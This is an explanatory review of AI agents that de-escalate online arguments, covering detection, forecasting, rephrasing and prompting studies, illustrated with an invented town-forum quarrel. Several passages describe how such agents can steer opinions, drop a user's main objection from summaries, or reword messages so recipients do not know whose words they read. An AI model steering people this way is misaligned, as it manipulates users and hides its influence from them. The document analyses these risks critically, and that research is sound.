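# AI agents that de-escalate online conflicts: whether they work and how they can steer people

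## What a de-escalation agent is meant to change

A de-escalation agent is software that intervenes in an online discussion to lower hostility between participants. Recent agents mostly run on large language models, programs that generate fluent text, so they can write a new message for each dispute instead of posting a stock warning. Some suggest gentler wording to a user who is about to post. Others reply to insults in public, talk privately with hostile users, or mediate between two opponents. Each agent has an operator who deploys it and writes its instructions. The operator may be a platform, a team of volunteer moderators, a researcher, or a government, and different operators can have different goals for their agents.

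In an invented example, Dana uses a town's online forum to propose closing Mill Street to cars on Saturdays. Omar, who has a shop there, answers that Saturday's sales pay his rent. Dana writes back, "Did you even read the plan?" Omar replies that people who have never run a business love telling others how to run theirs. Dana calls him selfish, he calls her an idiot, and two neighbours join in, one on each side. A week later, Dana and Omar argue again under a post about bin collection.

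The first two messages are a useful disagreement, since the town needs to know about the rent. In *Social Conflict*, the conflict scholar Pruitt (2007) defends moderate conflict like this because it stops groups from deciding too early and brings legitimate interests into the open. The problem is escalation, which he defines as a party's move to heavier tactics than before, such as going from requests to demands, then to angry statements, then to threats. A conflict spiral occurs when each side escalates in response to the other's last step.

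*From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) describes online flame wars as moving from a trigger to reciprocal amplification and then entrenchment. Dana's question about the plan is a typical trigger. *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) compared conversations that all began civilly. Those that opened with hedged remarks stayed civil more often than those that opened with forceful questions or direct language aimed at the other person. In the second stage, people retaliate. *Twitter Users' Behavioral Response to Toxic Replies* (2022), which draws on 79,800 conversations and nine weeks of tracking, reports that people who received toxic replies were more likely than other authors to reply in a toxic way themselves. Entrenchment then carries the quarrel into the bin thread. Pruitt writes that trust breaks down and the parties go from merely wanting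 to win to wanting to punish or discredit each other. Each sees only the other's aggression and its own self-defence, so neither feels any duty to stop. Neutral neighbours take sides, which leaves fewer people who could calm things down.

Some of the online evidence for the spiral is only correlational. *The Power of Social Norms* (2022) found that when the first reply to a toxic comment was also toxic, the rest of the conversation tended to be more toxic, but a topic that angers everybody would produce the same pattern without any retaliation. And most arguments don't spiral. Avalle and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, divided long threads into equal intervals and found that average toxicity stayed mostly level. Pruitt also thinks that most escalations subside fairly quickly. Many of the quarrels an agent joins would therefore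 have cooled anyway, so a test without a comparison group will overstate the agent's effect.

### Moderation, mediation and facilitation

Moderation means removing content or sanctioning users who break a community's rules. A moderator of the Mill Street thread would delete "idiot" and perhaps suspend Omar for a day. That would remove the insult without resolving the grievance, which is why Li and colleagues propose mediation instead. However, Heitmayer (2026), who analysed interviews with 32 Reddit moderators, describes part of their work as repairing broken norms through warnings and temporary bans, and excluding people who repeatedly refuse to change their behaviour.

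In mediation, a third party helps people in conflict to understand each other or settle, without deciding for them. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) adds that the parties must consent and that the mediator must be impartial, which is different from being neutral. An impartial mediator treats everyone fairly and has no material interest in the outcome, but may uphold certain principles and should tell the parties what they are. Consent and impartiality are hard conditions for an AI agent to meet, because Dana and Omar did not ask for a mediator and the agent's operator may have an interest in how their argument ends.

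Facilitators guide the process of a discussion, including who speaks, what the group sums up and what it asks next. A facilitator might restate the case for the closure alongside the worry about the rent, and invite residents who have not yet posted. Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *To Facilitate or not to Facilitate*, found no agreed definition of a facilitative intervention. Some researchers define it as stepping in where a discussion would otherwise derail, others as stepping in where a professional facilitator would have spoken, and others as stepping in where most people agree that help is needed. Tsirmpas and colleagues considered the first definition too narrow for their own experiment because facilitators also summarise, balance participation and inform newcomers.

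In practice the roles overlap. According to *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues, 2025), human moderators typically start with mild facilitation, then move to threats, and only then to discipline. An agent's label is therefore a poor guide to what it does, and it is more useful to ask what the agent is supposed to change.

### Five outcomes

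An agent in the Mill Street thread could change any of these:

- the wording of the thread, which researchers usually track with a toxicity score, a classifier's estimate of how likely people are to find a comment rude or to leave the discussion because of it
- how Dana and Omar behave later, under the bin post and elsewhere
- how they feel about each other and about the camp each belongs to (in politics, dislike and distrust of the other side, as distinct from disagreement on issues, goes by the name of affective polarization)
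- what they think about closing the street
- what the town decides

If the agent's interventions shift what people think or decide in a particular direction, that is steering, whether or not the operator intended it.

Success on one of these outcomes does not imply success on another. Li and colleagues had a language model play the quarrelling users after a mediator's message. The simulated users wrote fewer toxic words and exclamation marks, but their argumentativeness score hardly changed. Simulated users are weak evidence about real ones, but the result is plausible because people can continue the same fight in politer language. Feelings and opinions can also change separately. In the experiment behind *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025), participants either wrote or debated from the opposing side's point of view. Both exercises reduced polarization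 in the short term. At follow-up, only the debaters still showed less animosity, while changes in issue positions lasted more evenly across the groups.

Some designers of chatbots meant to reduce polarization count it as success when users move towards the middle of an opinion scale. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) argues that hostility can survive even among people whose views differ only slightly. Omar might come to accept closing the street on alternate Saturdays and still despise Dana as much as before. The opposite case, where hostility falls but the disagreement goes unaddressed, is harder to spot. If an agent's polite summaries kept leaving out the rent, the thread would grow calmer and its toxicity score would fall, but the town might close the street without weighing the main objection.

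### Empathy, perspective-taking and receptiveness

Many agents try to interrupt the spiral with an empathy-promoting intervention, a message or prompt meant to make someone consider or share another person's feelings or point of view. Korre and colleagues define empathy as the ability to understand others' perspectives and emotions and to respond accordingly. Perspective-taking is the more deliberate, cognitive part, such as when Dana works out how the closure looks from behind Omar's counter. Omar cannot directly observe Dana's empathy or perspective-taking, because both happen in her mind.

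A de-escalation agent is meant to make a visible change in conversational receptiveness, which Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020), in *Conversational receptiveness*, define as language that communicates a willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* presents an updated algorithm for scoring it. The algorithm adds the most points for phrases such as "I understand" and "you are right", and a few for "I think" and "maybe". It subtracts points for "never", "would not", "just" and "only", and very slightly for "because" and "therefore". The measure is noisy, since human raters asked which of two messages was more receptive agreed with one another only 60.6% of the time, and the algorithm did about as well.

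Receptiveness interests builders of agents because people return it. In the same research, students on two online courses replied more receptively to classmates who had written receptively, even across ideological lines. Among students who disagreed, though, the association shrank from 0.11 to 0.06 (standardised coefficients) once the analysis allowed for the thread and each student's usual style. The experiments, which are stronger evidence, found that training one person in the technique made an untrained political opponent write more receptively too. Yeomans and colleagues also found that Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptive posts drew fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them, although that comparison was not randomised.

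### The doorstep experiments

Much of the hope that a short, respectful conversation can soften entrenched attitudes comes from studies of political canvassing in the United States. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, reported that a single conversation of about ten minutes, in which canvassers encouraged voters to take the perspective of others, reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, reported three more field experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven places.

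They started from a theory of why argument fails. To give way, people must admit they were wrong, and they may also feel manipulated. Condemning them makes giving way even harder. A story is harder to rebut than a claim and feels less like pressure, and a listener who doesn't judge makes it safer to concede something. Ideally, voters say the conclusion aloud without being prompted, and hearing themselves say it persuades them.

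Kalla and Broockman's first experiment, in late 2018, concerned attitudes towards unauthorised immigrants. They recruited voters through an apparently unrelated survey and randomly assigned them to one of three conversations. In the full version, canvassers asked for the voter's view, told a story about an immigrant they knew (or about themselves), and asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion. They listened without criticising anything the voter said, and only then corrected misconceptions and made their case. The abbreviated version kept the corrections and the case but dropped the stories. The third group had a brief chat about something else. Compared with that group, the full conversation reduced exclusionary attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations (SD), and the effect lasted at least four months. The abbreviated version reduced them by 0.02 SD, which was statistically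 indistinguishable from zero. It also took 5 minutes rather than 11, so the difference in length might explain the result, but Kalla and Broockman reply that longer conversations did no better in their second experiment.

The second experiment tested ways to reduce prejudice against transgender people. Canvassers showed some voters a video of a transgender woman's story. They showed others the video and also exchanged personal stories with them. Each version had an effect of 0.08. In the third experiment, canvassers exchanged stories with voters by telephone, and the effect was 0.04.

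Later studies tested parts of the package separately, and their results are relevant to writing an agent's instructions. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, found that hearing about the other group's experience was enough, and that the effect was no weaker without prompts asking voters to recall a parallel experience of their own. Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025), in *Listen for a change?*, varied storytelling and listening independently in video conversations with 1,485 people. The story changed attitudes for at least five weeks. Good listening improved participants' opinion of the speaker but did not make the conversations more persuasive.

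The listening mostly improved the relationship, while the story changed opinions. On this evidence, an agent that acknowledges both sides and tells nobody's story has a fair chance of being liked but is unlikely to change views. An agent that tells a moving story from one side is using a tested method of persuasion. That suited the canvassers, who were campaigning for particular policies, but a supposedly neutral agent that did the same would be steering people. The experiments are only indirect evidence about de-escalation, because they measured attitudes towards a third group and the canvassers were talking to strangers at their doors, not to people in the middle of a fight.

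### Reading the numbers

An SD effect is the difference between two groups' averages, expressed as a fraction of the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. If scores on a 100-point scale of warmth have a standard deviation of 25, an effect of 0.08 is 2 points. That would move the average person from the 50th percentile of the untreated group to about the 53rd. Kalla and Broockman also report the effect in their first experiment as a rise from 29% to 33% in the average share of inclusive policies that voters strongly supported. Their main estimates include people who opened the door but declined to talk. Among those who entered the full conversation, they estimate an effect of 0.12.

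Researchers who count events, such as toxic comments per user, often report a rate ratio, which is the rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.8 means 20% fewer events. The base rate still matters because a ratio of 0.8 can mean 400 toxic comments instead of 500, or 8 instead of 10.

A null result is more informative when the test could have detected a meaningful effect. The experiment that tested the abbreviated conversation detected no effect from it, which is informative because the same experiment did detect an effect from the full version and a difference between the two. In the second experiment, the difference between the two kinds of storytelling was also not statistically significant, but Kalla and Broockman say their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference.

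### What an agent can say, and where

Designers often base an agent's messages on five conflict-management styles, which the Thomas-Kilmann model arranges by assertiveness (how hard a party presses its own concerns) and cooperativeness (how much it tries to satisfy the other party's). Smoothing is also called accommodating, and confronting is also called competing or forcing.

| Style | Assertiveness and cooperativeness | What an agent might write to Dana and Omar |
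|---|---|---|
| Avoiding | Low, low | "Perhaps leave this for tonight and come back to it tomorrow." |
| Smoothing | Low, high | "You both care about this street, and the worry about rent is a fair one." |
| Compromising | Middling, middling | "Could you both live with every other Saturday?" |
| Confronting | High, low | "Calling people idiots breaks the forum's rules. Stop now." |
| Collaborating | High, high | "Dana, what should the closure achieve? Omar, which hours bring in the most money?" |

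The model fits an agent imperfectly because it describes people with something at stake, and an agent has nothing at stake. The compromising message also proposes an outcome, while the collaborating message leaves the outcome to Dana and Omar. Whether the argument goes quiet is a poor guide to which style worked. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), where language models played the disputants, mediation succeeded in 54% of cases when the disputants avoided the conflict, 95% when they compromised and 93% when they collaborated. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* reports that, among real respondents in Britain and the United States, a respectful tone and evidence-based counterarguments increased openness to other views, but signalling a willingness to compromise had no significant effect.

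The same sentence can also have different effects depending on where it appears. Before a message is sent, an agent can offer its author a gentler version, as in the GPT-3 experiment on gun-control conversations that the sociologist Christopher Bail describes in Duke Today's *Bridging Political Divides With Artificial Intelligence*. Omar may then never see the insult, though he may not know that software helped write what he reads. A public reply comes after the damage, but everyone in the thread can see it, including bystanders. One form is counterspeech, which challenges hostile or hateful speech instead of removing it.

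In a private chat, the agent talks with the user without an audience. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) used this approach with Reddit users who had posted toxic comments. The person those comments targeted takes no part in the chat. Finally, an agent can join a conversation as a third party and address both opponents or a whole group while they are still talking. It can ask Omar about his busiest hours and pass his answer on to Dana. Because it chooses what to ask and what to repeat, it has more opportunity to influence the group's decision than it would in the other placements.

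## Deciding when the agent should step in

Wherever an agent speaks, its builder has to decide what triggers it. The simplest trigger is an insult already posted. A forecast can trigger the agent earlier, while a thread is still civil but looks likely to turn hostile. An agent that takes part in a live conversation needs broader rules, because it may also have to speak when two people talk past each other or one of them goes quiet. In the Mill Street thread, an insult detector would respond to "idiot", a forecaster might respond to "Did you even read the plan?", and a live facilitator might already have asked Omar about the rent.

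### Detecting an insult

Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, built a detector for a bot that replied to insults on Reddit. They trained their own classifier because existing ones flagged too many comments that human readers did not consider insulting. Three crowdworkers labelled each of about 4,500 comments, and the team used the majority label. It fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt for classifying text, on 4,000 of these comments. The team then added a grammatical rule that the comment had to contain "you", probably as the subject, closely connected to a word from a list of insults. The bot could reply only if BERT and the rule both flagged the comment.

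The rule makes the bot more cautious, but it also causes it to miss some personal remarks. Omar's remark about people who have never run a business is plainly aimed at Dana, but the detector would miss it because it doesn't contain the word "you".

On a test set of 547 comments, 272 of them insults, 88% of the comments BERT flagged were insults (its precision), and it flagged 60% of all the insults (its recall). Hemphill and colleagues give no figures for BERT and the rule together. Because a comment has to pass both to be flagged, the rule can only remove flags. The full detector therefore catches no more insults than BERT alone and wrongly flags no more harmless comments, but the published figures don't show how large either difference is.

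The precision of 0.88 also depends on a test set that was half insults. Suppose that in an ordinary forum 3% of comments are insults. Out of 10,000 comments, 300 are insults and BERT catches 180. It correctly passes 92% of harmless comments, but the other 8% of 9,700 is 776. The agent would post 956 replies, and only about one in five would be deserved. The same error rates give very different results in different forums:

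| Share of comments that are insults | Insults caught per 10,000 comments | Harmless comments flagged | Share of replies deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 400 | 88% |
| 10% | 600 | 720 | 45% |
| 3% | 180 | 776 | 19% |
| 1% | 60 | 792 | 7% |

To get back to 88% in the forum with 3% insults, the detector would have to flag about 0.25% of harmless comments instead of 8%. The Reddit experiment ran in 2019 and 2020, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would need to flag harmless comments about thirty times less often. Wrong replies also make any test of the bot harder to interpret (the Reddit experiment had mixed results), because some of the people who receive a reply have insulted nobody.

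### Forecasting that a thread will turn hostile

A derailment forecaster estimates, after every new comment, the probability that the conversation will end in a personal attack. If the estimate passes a fixed threshold, the software raises an alert. Researchers train these models on finished conversations to predict, from all the earlier comments, whether the last one is an attack. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) point out in *Wait! There's a Way Out* that models trained this way learn to recognise tension that is about to turn into an attack, but learn little about tension that passes.

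*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models that predict whether a conversation will turn hostile. It tested them on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Half of the conversations ended with a comment that moderators removed for rudeness or hostility. The best model was right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and its correct alerts came about four comments before the attack. It also raised an alert in 34% of the conversations that stayed civil. If 5% of a forum's threads derailed, rather than half, a model with these error rates would catch 38 of the 50 bad threads in every 1,000 and raise about 325 false alarms.

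People raise fewer false alarms than models do. Kim and colleagues had nine volunteers read conversations one comment at a time and decide after each whether to raise an alert or read on. In the second round, the volunteers were about as accurate as the best model, but they raised false alarms in 15.6% of civil conversations, compared with the model's 36.2% on the same sample. They also missed more attacks. They seem to have held back selectively, when they expected a quarrel to cool, rather than simply waiting for more tension. On average, they raised alerts at a lower estimated risk than the model did.

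The researchers then tried to make the software wait in the same way. Whenever the estimated risk passes the threshold, a language model writes ten possible next replies, and the forecaster scores the conversation again with each one. If at least eight of the ten bring the risk back below the threshold, the software waits for the real reply. After "Did you even read the plan?", for instance, it would generate ten possible answers from Omar and wait if nearly all of them were calm. This cut false alarms from 34.3% to 26.7% of civil conversations with no loss of overall accuracy, though the share of attacks it caught fell from 76.1% to 68.4%. Raising the ordinary threshold, without generating any replies, worked nearly as well. It caught 66.8% of attacks at the same rate of false alarms, although the researchers had to choose that threshold using the test data.

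### Warning people about rising tension

*Thread With Caution* (Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2022) describes ConvoWizard, a browser extension for ChangeMyView that showed the forecast to the person about to reply. When a user pressed "reply", it showed a red warning if it estimated the risk of an uncivil next comment at above 0.55. While the user typed, it rescored the draft every five seconds and showed whether the draft raised or lowered the risk. Its messages described tension in the conversation and avoided blaming anyone or telling the user what to do.

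Forty-seven people finished a first month with the extension always on. Fourteen went on to finish two more months in which the extension randomly showed or hid its feedback on each post. Chang and colleagues compared 334 matched pairs of replies written with and without the feedback. In tense conversations, users who saw the warning spent 9% longer on their drafts (190 seconds against 174). The estimated risk of their drafts tended to fall slightly as they wrote, whereas without the warning it tended to rise slightly. Both correlations were tiny (−0.06 and 0.05).

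In the survey after the first month, 54% of users believed the tool had stopped them from posting something they would have regretted. This is encouraging, but the users were volunteers with an interest in civility. Drafting time also rose by 7% in conversations without a warning. That increase was not statistically significant, but it is close enough to the 9% delay to leave doubt about whether the warning caused it. The risk score is a weak outcome measure because the tool showed it to users. One user reported, "I kept rewording my reply until it stopped showing up orange." The experiment could not show whether the conversations went better afterwards.

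False alarms were the most common complaint about accuracy, with 62% of users calling them a common problem, compared with 34% for missed tension. One user said everything seemed to be in danger, and another stopped paying attention because the feedback on drafts kept flipping. These complaints fit the later benchmark by Tran and colleagues, in which CRAFT, the type of model behind ConvoWizard, raised an alert in 55.5% of civil conversations. They also propose measuring whether a forecaster withdraws its alarm when a conversation recovers. This matters for a tool like ConvoWizard because a warning that stays red after someone has apologised gives the user no reason to keep trying.

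### Rules for a live facilitator

A facilitator in a live chat can speak after any message, so its rules have to limit how often it does. The project page *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation* describes one built on DeliberateLab, a platform for running conversation experiments. It may step in when it finds any of these:

- a rebuttal or counter-argument
- frustration or dismissiveness
- an unsupported or one-sided claim
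- both people restating their own views without engaging with the other's

The facilitator stays silent once the two participants have genuinely resolved their disagreement. It can intervene only a few times per session, with at least eight participant messages between interventions. A separate assistant invites a participant to say more if they have recently written less than about half as many words as the other, and it restarts the conversation after a long silence. Before speaking, this assistant checks that the facilitator has not just spoken.

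Nearly every disagreement contains a rebuttal, so this agent must rely mostly on the cap and the gap to avoid speaking too often. These limits can also keep it quiet at the wrong time. Omar's counter-argument about the rent is the second message in the thread. If the agent responded to it, it could not speak again until after the tenth message, but the word "idiot" appears by the sixth. A builder could reserve one intervention for open hostility, or let an insult override the gap. The live study of the DeliberateLab facilitator is still running, so there are no results yet on whether the facilitator's timing helps.

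Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, used scores instead of a fixed gap to decide when the agent should step in. After new messages, one language model rated three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much each would help: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or a devil's advocate argument. If the highest score was above 70, a second model wrote the message. If a participant posted in the meantime, the system discarded its message and started again. The researchers checked the threshold on pilot conversations, looking for interruptions and for silences when the agent should have spoken. The 138 groups in the experiment were choosing a job candidate, not quarrelling. The experiment compared the agent with no facilitator, so it does not show how much the timing contributed.

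Simply telling a model to use its judgement has worked badly. *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (2025) found that language models acting as facilitators in simulated discussions intervened at nearly every opportunity, although they were told to do so only when necessary. Tsirmpas and colleagues asked ten computational social scientists whether they would step into each of 721 short excerpts from real discussions, and most usually chose to stay out. Six open-source models chose to intervene far more often, and the disagreement was sharpest over excerpts in which people calmly told stories.

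When asked instead to predict where real facilitators had spoken, some of those models flagged almost every point and others almost none. A small classifier trained for the task was steadier. It found 56% of the moments when facilitators had spoken, but 60% of its alerts came where none had. Larger current models may do better than these six. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) instead uses a model to review past transcripts for badly timed interventions and turn them into general rules based on visible signals, such as a long gap, a pointed remark or someone leaving.

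### Language models as judges of discussion quality

An agent could also step in when a discussion's deliberative quality drops. Deliberative quality includes whether people give reasons, stay civil and respond to each other. Kroon, Trilling and colleagues (2025), in *Can we use automated approaches to measure the quality of online political discussion?*, checked more than 50 automated measures against 3,862 hand-coded comments on news videos. Newer methods, including generative models, did better than word lists and other simple tools. But the size of the advantage depended strongly on what was being measured, and models of the same general kind varied widely.

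By 2026, results had improved for some of the subtler qualities. In *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, Frey, Puschmann and colleagues (2026) tested several open-weight models and used the one with the best balance of accuracy and cost to analyze 64,223 German comments about climate change. They report that models can reliably identify emotion and storytelling as well as civility and reasoning, though these remain hard to detect when the cues are implicit and depend on context. An agent also has to meet a higher standard than reliability across thousands of comments. Scattered errors may hardly affect a comparison between two groups of users, but when an agent acts on a single comment, each error affects a particular person.

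How an agent should interpret banter depends on context. Before automating their bot, Hemphill and colleagues had a team member post replies by hand and watch how communities reacted. They then excluded forums about sports, gaming, mental health and men's rights, where they had seen background hostility and patterns of acceptable teasing. Irony is also hard to judge, because a remark can look sarcastic until its author explains that it was sincere.

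Community norms are harder still, because the right response can depend on who is speaking. The Reddit moderators whom Heitmayer studied treated users somewhat less equally so that they could exclude those who acted in bad faith. A model that scores only Omar's comment has no information about whether he usually apologises the next morning.

*From DQI to C-DQI* (2026) proposes asking several models and averaging their answers. This reduces the effect of any one model's quirks, but it won't remove a misreading that the models share. Tsirmpas and colleagues found 36 excerpts where the models' majority verdict matched no human participant's verdict.

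### What each error costs

An agent can stay silent when it should speak, in which case the quarrel may escalate, or it can interrupt people who were managing well. Kim and colleagues warn that needless interventions can disrupt legitimate disagreement and suppress minority views. People also learn to ignore warranted interventions after repeated false alarms. Even a well-timed message takes up attention. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), participants found a language-model facilitator more distracting than a human one, and its messages were much longer.

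A builder can use these harms to set a threshold for how sure the agent must be before it speaks. Speaking is worthwhile when the probability that it is needed, multiplied by the benefit, exceeds the probability that it isn't, multiplied by the harm. If an undeserved public rebuke does four times as much harm as a deserved one does good, the agent should be at least 80% sure. If a mistaken private warning does only a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good, 20% is enough. In the forum with 3% insults, BERT's flags are right 19% of the time, which is just under the threshold for the private warning and far below the one for the rebuke.

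The forecaster's probabilities must be calibrated to the forum where the agent will work. A forecaster trained on conversations of which half derailed will probably overstate the risk in a forum where few do, so when it predicts a 55% chance of derailment, the actual chance may be much lower. Before letting the agent post, an operator can run it silently for a few weeks and have people who know the community read the comments it flags. If most of them are jokes between regulars, the operator can raise the threshold or have the agent alert a moderator instead of posting.

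## Suggesting gentler wording before a message is sent

An agent's mistakes do little harm if it responds to a message that only the writer has seen. The writer can dismiss the suggestion, and no one else finds out if the agent mistook a joke for an insult. Some agents only ask the writer to reconsider. Others also suggest new wording, which saves the writer effort but makes it less clear whose words the recipient is reading.

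### Rephrasing in conversations about guns

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested wording suggestions from GPT-3, a 2020 language model far weaker than current ones. In October 2022 they recruited 1,574 people in the United States and paired those who wanted stricter gun laws with those who thought the laws were about right or should be less strict. Each pair discussed gun policy in a text chat. In randomly selected chats, one of the two people had an assistant that suggested wording.

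The assistant held back that person's first message of more than four words, and then one in every other turn. GPT-3 offered three alternatives, and the person could send one of them, edit it, or send the original. The assistant did this whatever the message's tone, so the experiment didn't need to detect insults. Some of the messages it held back were probably already polite.

An example in Duke Today begins with one person calling guns a stain on democracy and the other answering that guns help protect it. The first person types, "You are incredibly naive." GPT-3 then offers these openings:

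- a restatement, which repeats the other person's point to show that the sender has heard it: "I understand that you value guns ..."
- a validation, which treats the other view as legitimate without agreeing with it: "I appreciate that you want to protect democracy ..."
- a politer version of the message: "I think maybe you haven't considered this ..."

The polite version keeps the criticism that the other person has missed something and drops the insult. The validation acknowledges the reason the other person gave. The restatement is less accurate, because the other person was talking about protecting democracy and might not feel heard by a reply about valuing guns. The original message also contains no argument, so GPT-3 has to give the sender something to say. But Omar's remark about people who have never run a business does contain a point, that Dana may not know what a bad Saturday costs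 a shop, and a version that only thanked Dana for caring about the street would lose it.

People accepted 1,798 of 2,742 suggestions, or about two-thirds. Roughly 40% of the accepted ones were politer versions, and restatements and validations made up about 30% each. (The article's analysis of the wording covers 899 replaced messages, exactly half of 1,798, and the article doesn't explain the difference. If both totals count everything twice, the acceptance rate is still two-thirds.)

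The accepted versions contained more hedging, agreement and acknowledgement than the originals, and the mix of topics stayed the same. But a comparison of topics would not show whether the rewording had weakened an author's stated position on, for example, background checks. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that ChatGPT made political replies more civil but also moved them towards the political orientation of whatever they were answering.

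### Who benefited, and for how long

After the chat, Argyle and colleagues measured conversation quality by asking participants, for example, whether they felt heard and understood by their partner. They also measured democratic reciprocity, the willingness to give political opponents the same right to express and advocate their views that one wants for oneself. The reciprocity questions were about everyone who disagreed with the participant about guns, not just the chat partner.

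The benefits went mostly to the partner, who had no assistant. When the sender received at least one set of suggestions, the partner's rating of the conversation rose by 4 percentage points and the partner's democratic reciprocity by 2.5, compared with chats without an assistant. Among partners in chats long enough for all four planned sets, reciprocity rose by about 6 points. The people who had the assistant did not rate their conversations higher, which is unsurprising, since nobody was helping their partners to validate them. Their democratic reciprocity did rise, by an amount statistically indistinguishable from their partners'.

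The 6-point estimate is less certain than the others because only 44% of participants were in chats that ran to the planned length. Argyle and colleagues compared them with people in equally long chats without the assistant. The comparison is fair only if the suggestions did not affect who stayed, and the researchers report several checks that support that assumption. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the new wording from the effect of the interruption, because only people with the assistant had to stop and read three alternatives before sending a message.

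Views on gun policy shifted slightly in all the chats, and the researchers found no evidence that the assistant added to the shift. In a follow-up nearly three months later, they found no evidence that the benefits had lasted, and they suggest that a lasting effect may need repeated help. An operator who wants Dana and Omar to stay civil under the bin post should therefore expect to keep the assistant running.

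The team later found roughly the opposite. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, messages written by a language model made people's policy positions more moderate but may not have changed their attitudes towards those who disagreed with them.

It is less clear that rephrasing would help once a quarrel has started. Bail told Duke Today that the researchers designed the chatbot to shape a conversation from the start, not to calm people who were already arguing. The effects were largest where the two people had disagreed most about guns, which is encouraging, but these were strangers, and the result may not hold for neighbours who are already fighting.

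### What gentler wording should contain

Argyle and colleagues changed how people worded their messages. A newer experiment tested which features of a message lead to better replies. King's College London's *The key to better online debate* (2025) publicised it with the finding that a respectful tone and a willingness to compromise can double the likelihood of a high-quality response. The paper on the experiment, *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, reports somewhat less dramatic results.

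The researchers asked 3,303 people to state their position on a political issue that mattered to them, and GPT-4 wrote a counterargument. They randomly varied whether the counterargument relied on evidence or emotion, whether it was respectful, whether it signalled openness to compromise, and whether its supposed author mentioned a party. They counted a reply as high-quality if it contained no disrespect or partisan attack and either gave a well-connected reason or showed willingness to compromise.

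A respectful tone made such a reply more likely by 9 percentage points, evidence by 6, openness to compromise by 5, and leaving out party loyalties by 4 to 5. Respect and compromise alone would add about 14 points. All four features together would roughly double the rate, from 24% to 47%, according to a statistical estimate. In the groups of about 150 people who actually received the worst and best combinations, the rates were 29% and 47%.

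Readers also considered the reasoning in a rude counterargument weaker and its author less informed, whether the counterargument relied on evidence or emotion. Evidence and openness to compromise still helped when the tone was rude. None of the four features changed people's position on the issue or how certain they were of it.

Tone had the largest effect, and it is the feature an agent can most easily change without altering what the sender means. Adding evidence or an offer of compromise changes the content. If the agent adds "I could live with alternate Saturdays" to Omar's message, it is negotiating for him. It would be safer to ask Omar whether he would accept a compromise and let him name one. The experiment is only indirect evidence of how a human opponent would react to a reworded draft, because it covered a single exchange in which people answered a language model's counterargument.

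### Asking people to reconsider

A prompt can slow people down without writing anything for them. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) tested one on 219,052 Twitter users over six weeks. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time. When a user in the treatment group tried to send a reply that Twitter's classifier rated as offensive, the site showed the draft again and let the user send, edit or delete it. Nobody received more than two prompts a day. Before the test, human readers had judged 95% of a sample of such replies toxic, so false alarms were rare.

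Users sent 69% of the prompted replies as they were, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. In a hand-coded sample of 100 revisions, 37 were less offensive than the original, 3 were more offensive, 23 had no real change and 18 only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks. Suggested wording might help, because many people who were willing to revise did not write anything gentler.

Users in the prompted group sent an average of 5.8 offensive replies during the experiment, 6.4% fewer than the control group's 6.2. They did not post fewer replies in total, so the prompts apparently reduced offensive messages without driving people out of conversations. The effect was small partly because users in the prompted group received only about two prompts each, so most of their offensive replies went out without one.

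The prompt also affected what people wrote later. In the prompted group, 12.9% fewer people went on to write a fifth reply that qualified for a prompt. Other users' replies to prompted tweets were offensive 2.9% of the time, compared with 3.1% in the control group. This is a relative fall of nearly 6%, but a difference of only about two replies in every thousand.

Katsaros and colleagues also expected people to delete fewer tweets later, because they thought the prompt would prevent hasty posts that people would regret, but deletions did not change. Users cancelled 11% of replies at the first prompt and a smaller share at each later one. An operator who shows the same message every time will probably train people to click past it, and the researchers recommend varying the text and design.

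### Guidance from a community's own rules

Twitter applied one definition of offensiveness to everyone. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) tested a Reddit feature that lets each community's moderators write their own checks. A check looks for a keyword or a pattern of characters while the user is drafting, and it can show a message or block the post. In the question-and-answer community AskReddit, for example, a check can block a title that doesn't end with a question mark. Most of these checks have little to do with civility, but the trial shows what happens when software corrects people before they post.

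The trial ran for 63 days in 33 communities whose moderators had chosen to take part. Reddit randomly gave the feature to half of the 97,616 people who began drafting a post on its desktop site. People with guidance submitted 13% fewer posts, but moderators or automated filters removed 47.3% of them, compared with 56.5% in the control group, so 5.8% more posts stayed up. Other users reported the guided group's posts 9.4% less often. People with guidance also received more comments and upvotes per person, although some of the extra ones might otherwise have gone to people without guidance, because the two groups' posts competed for the same readers.

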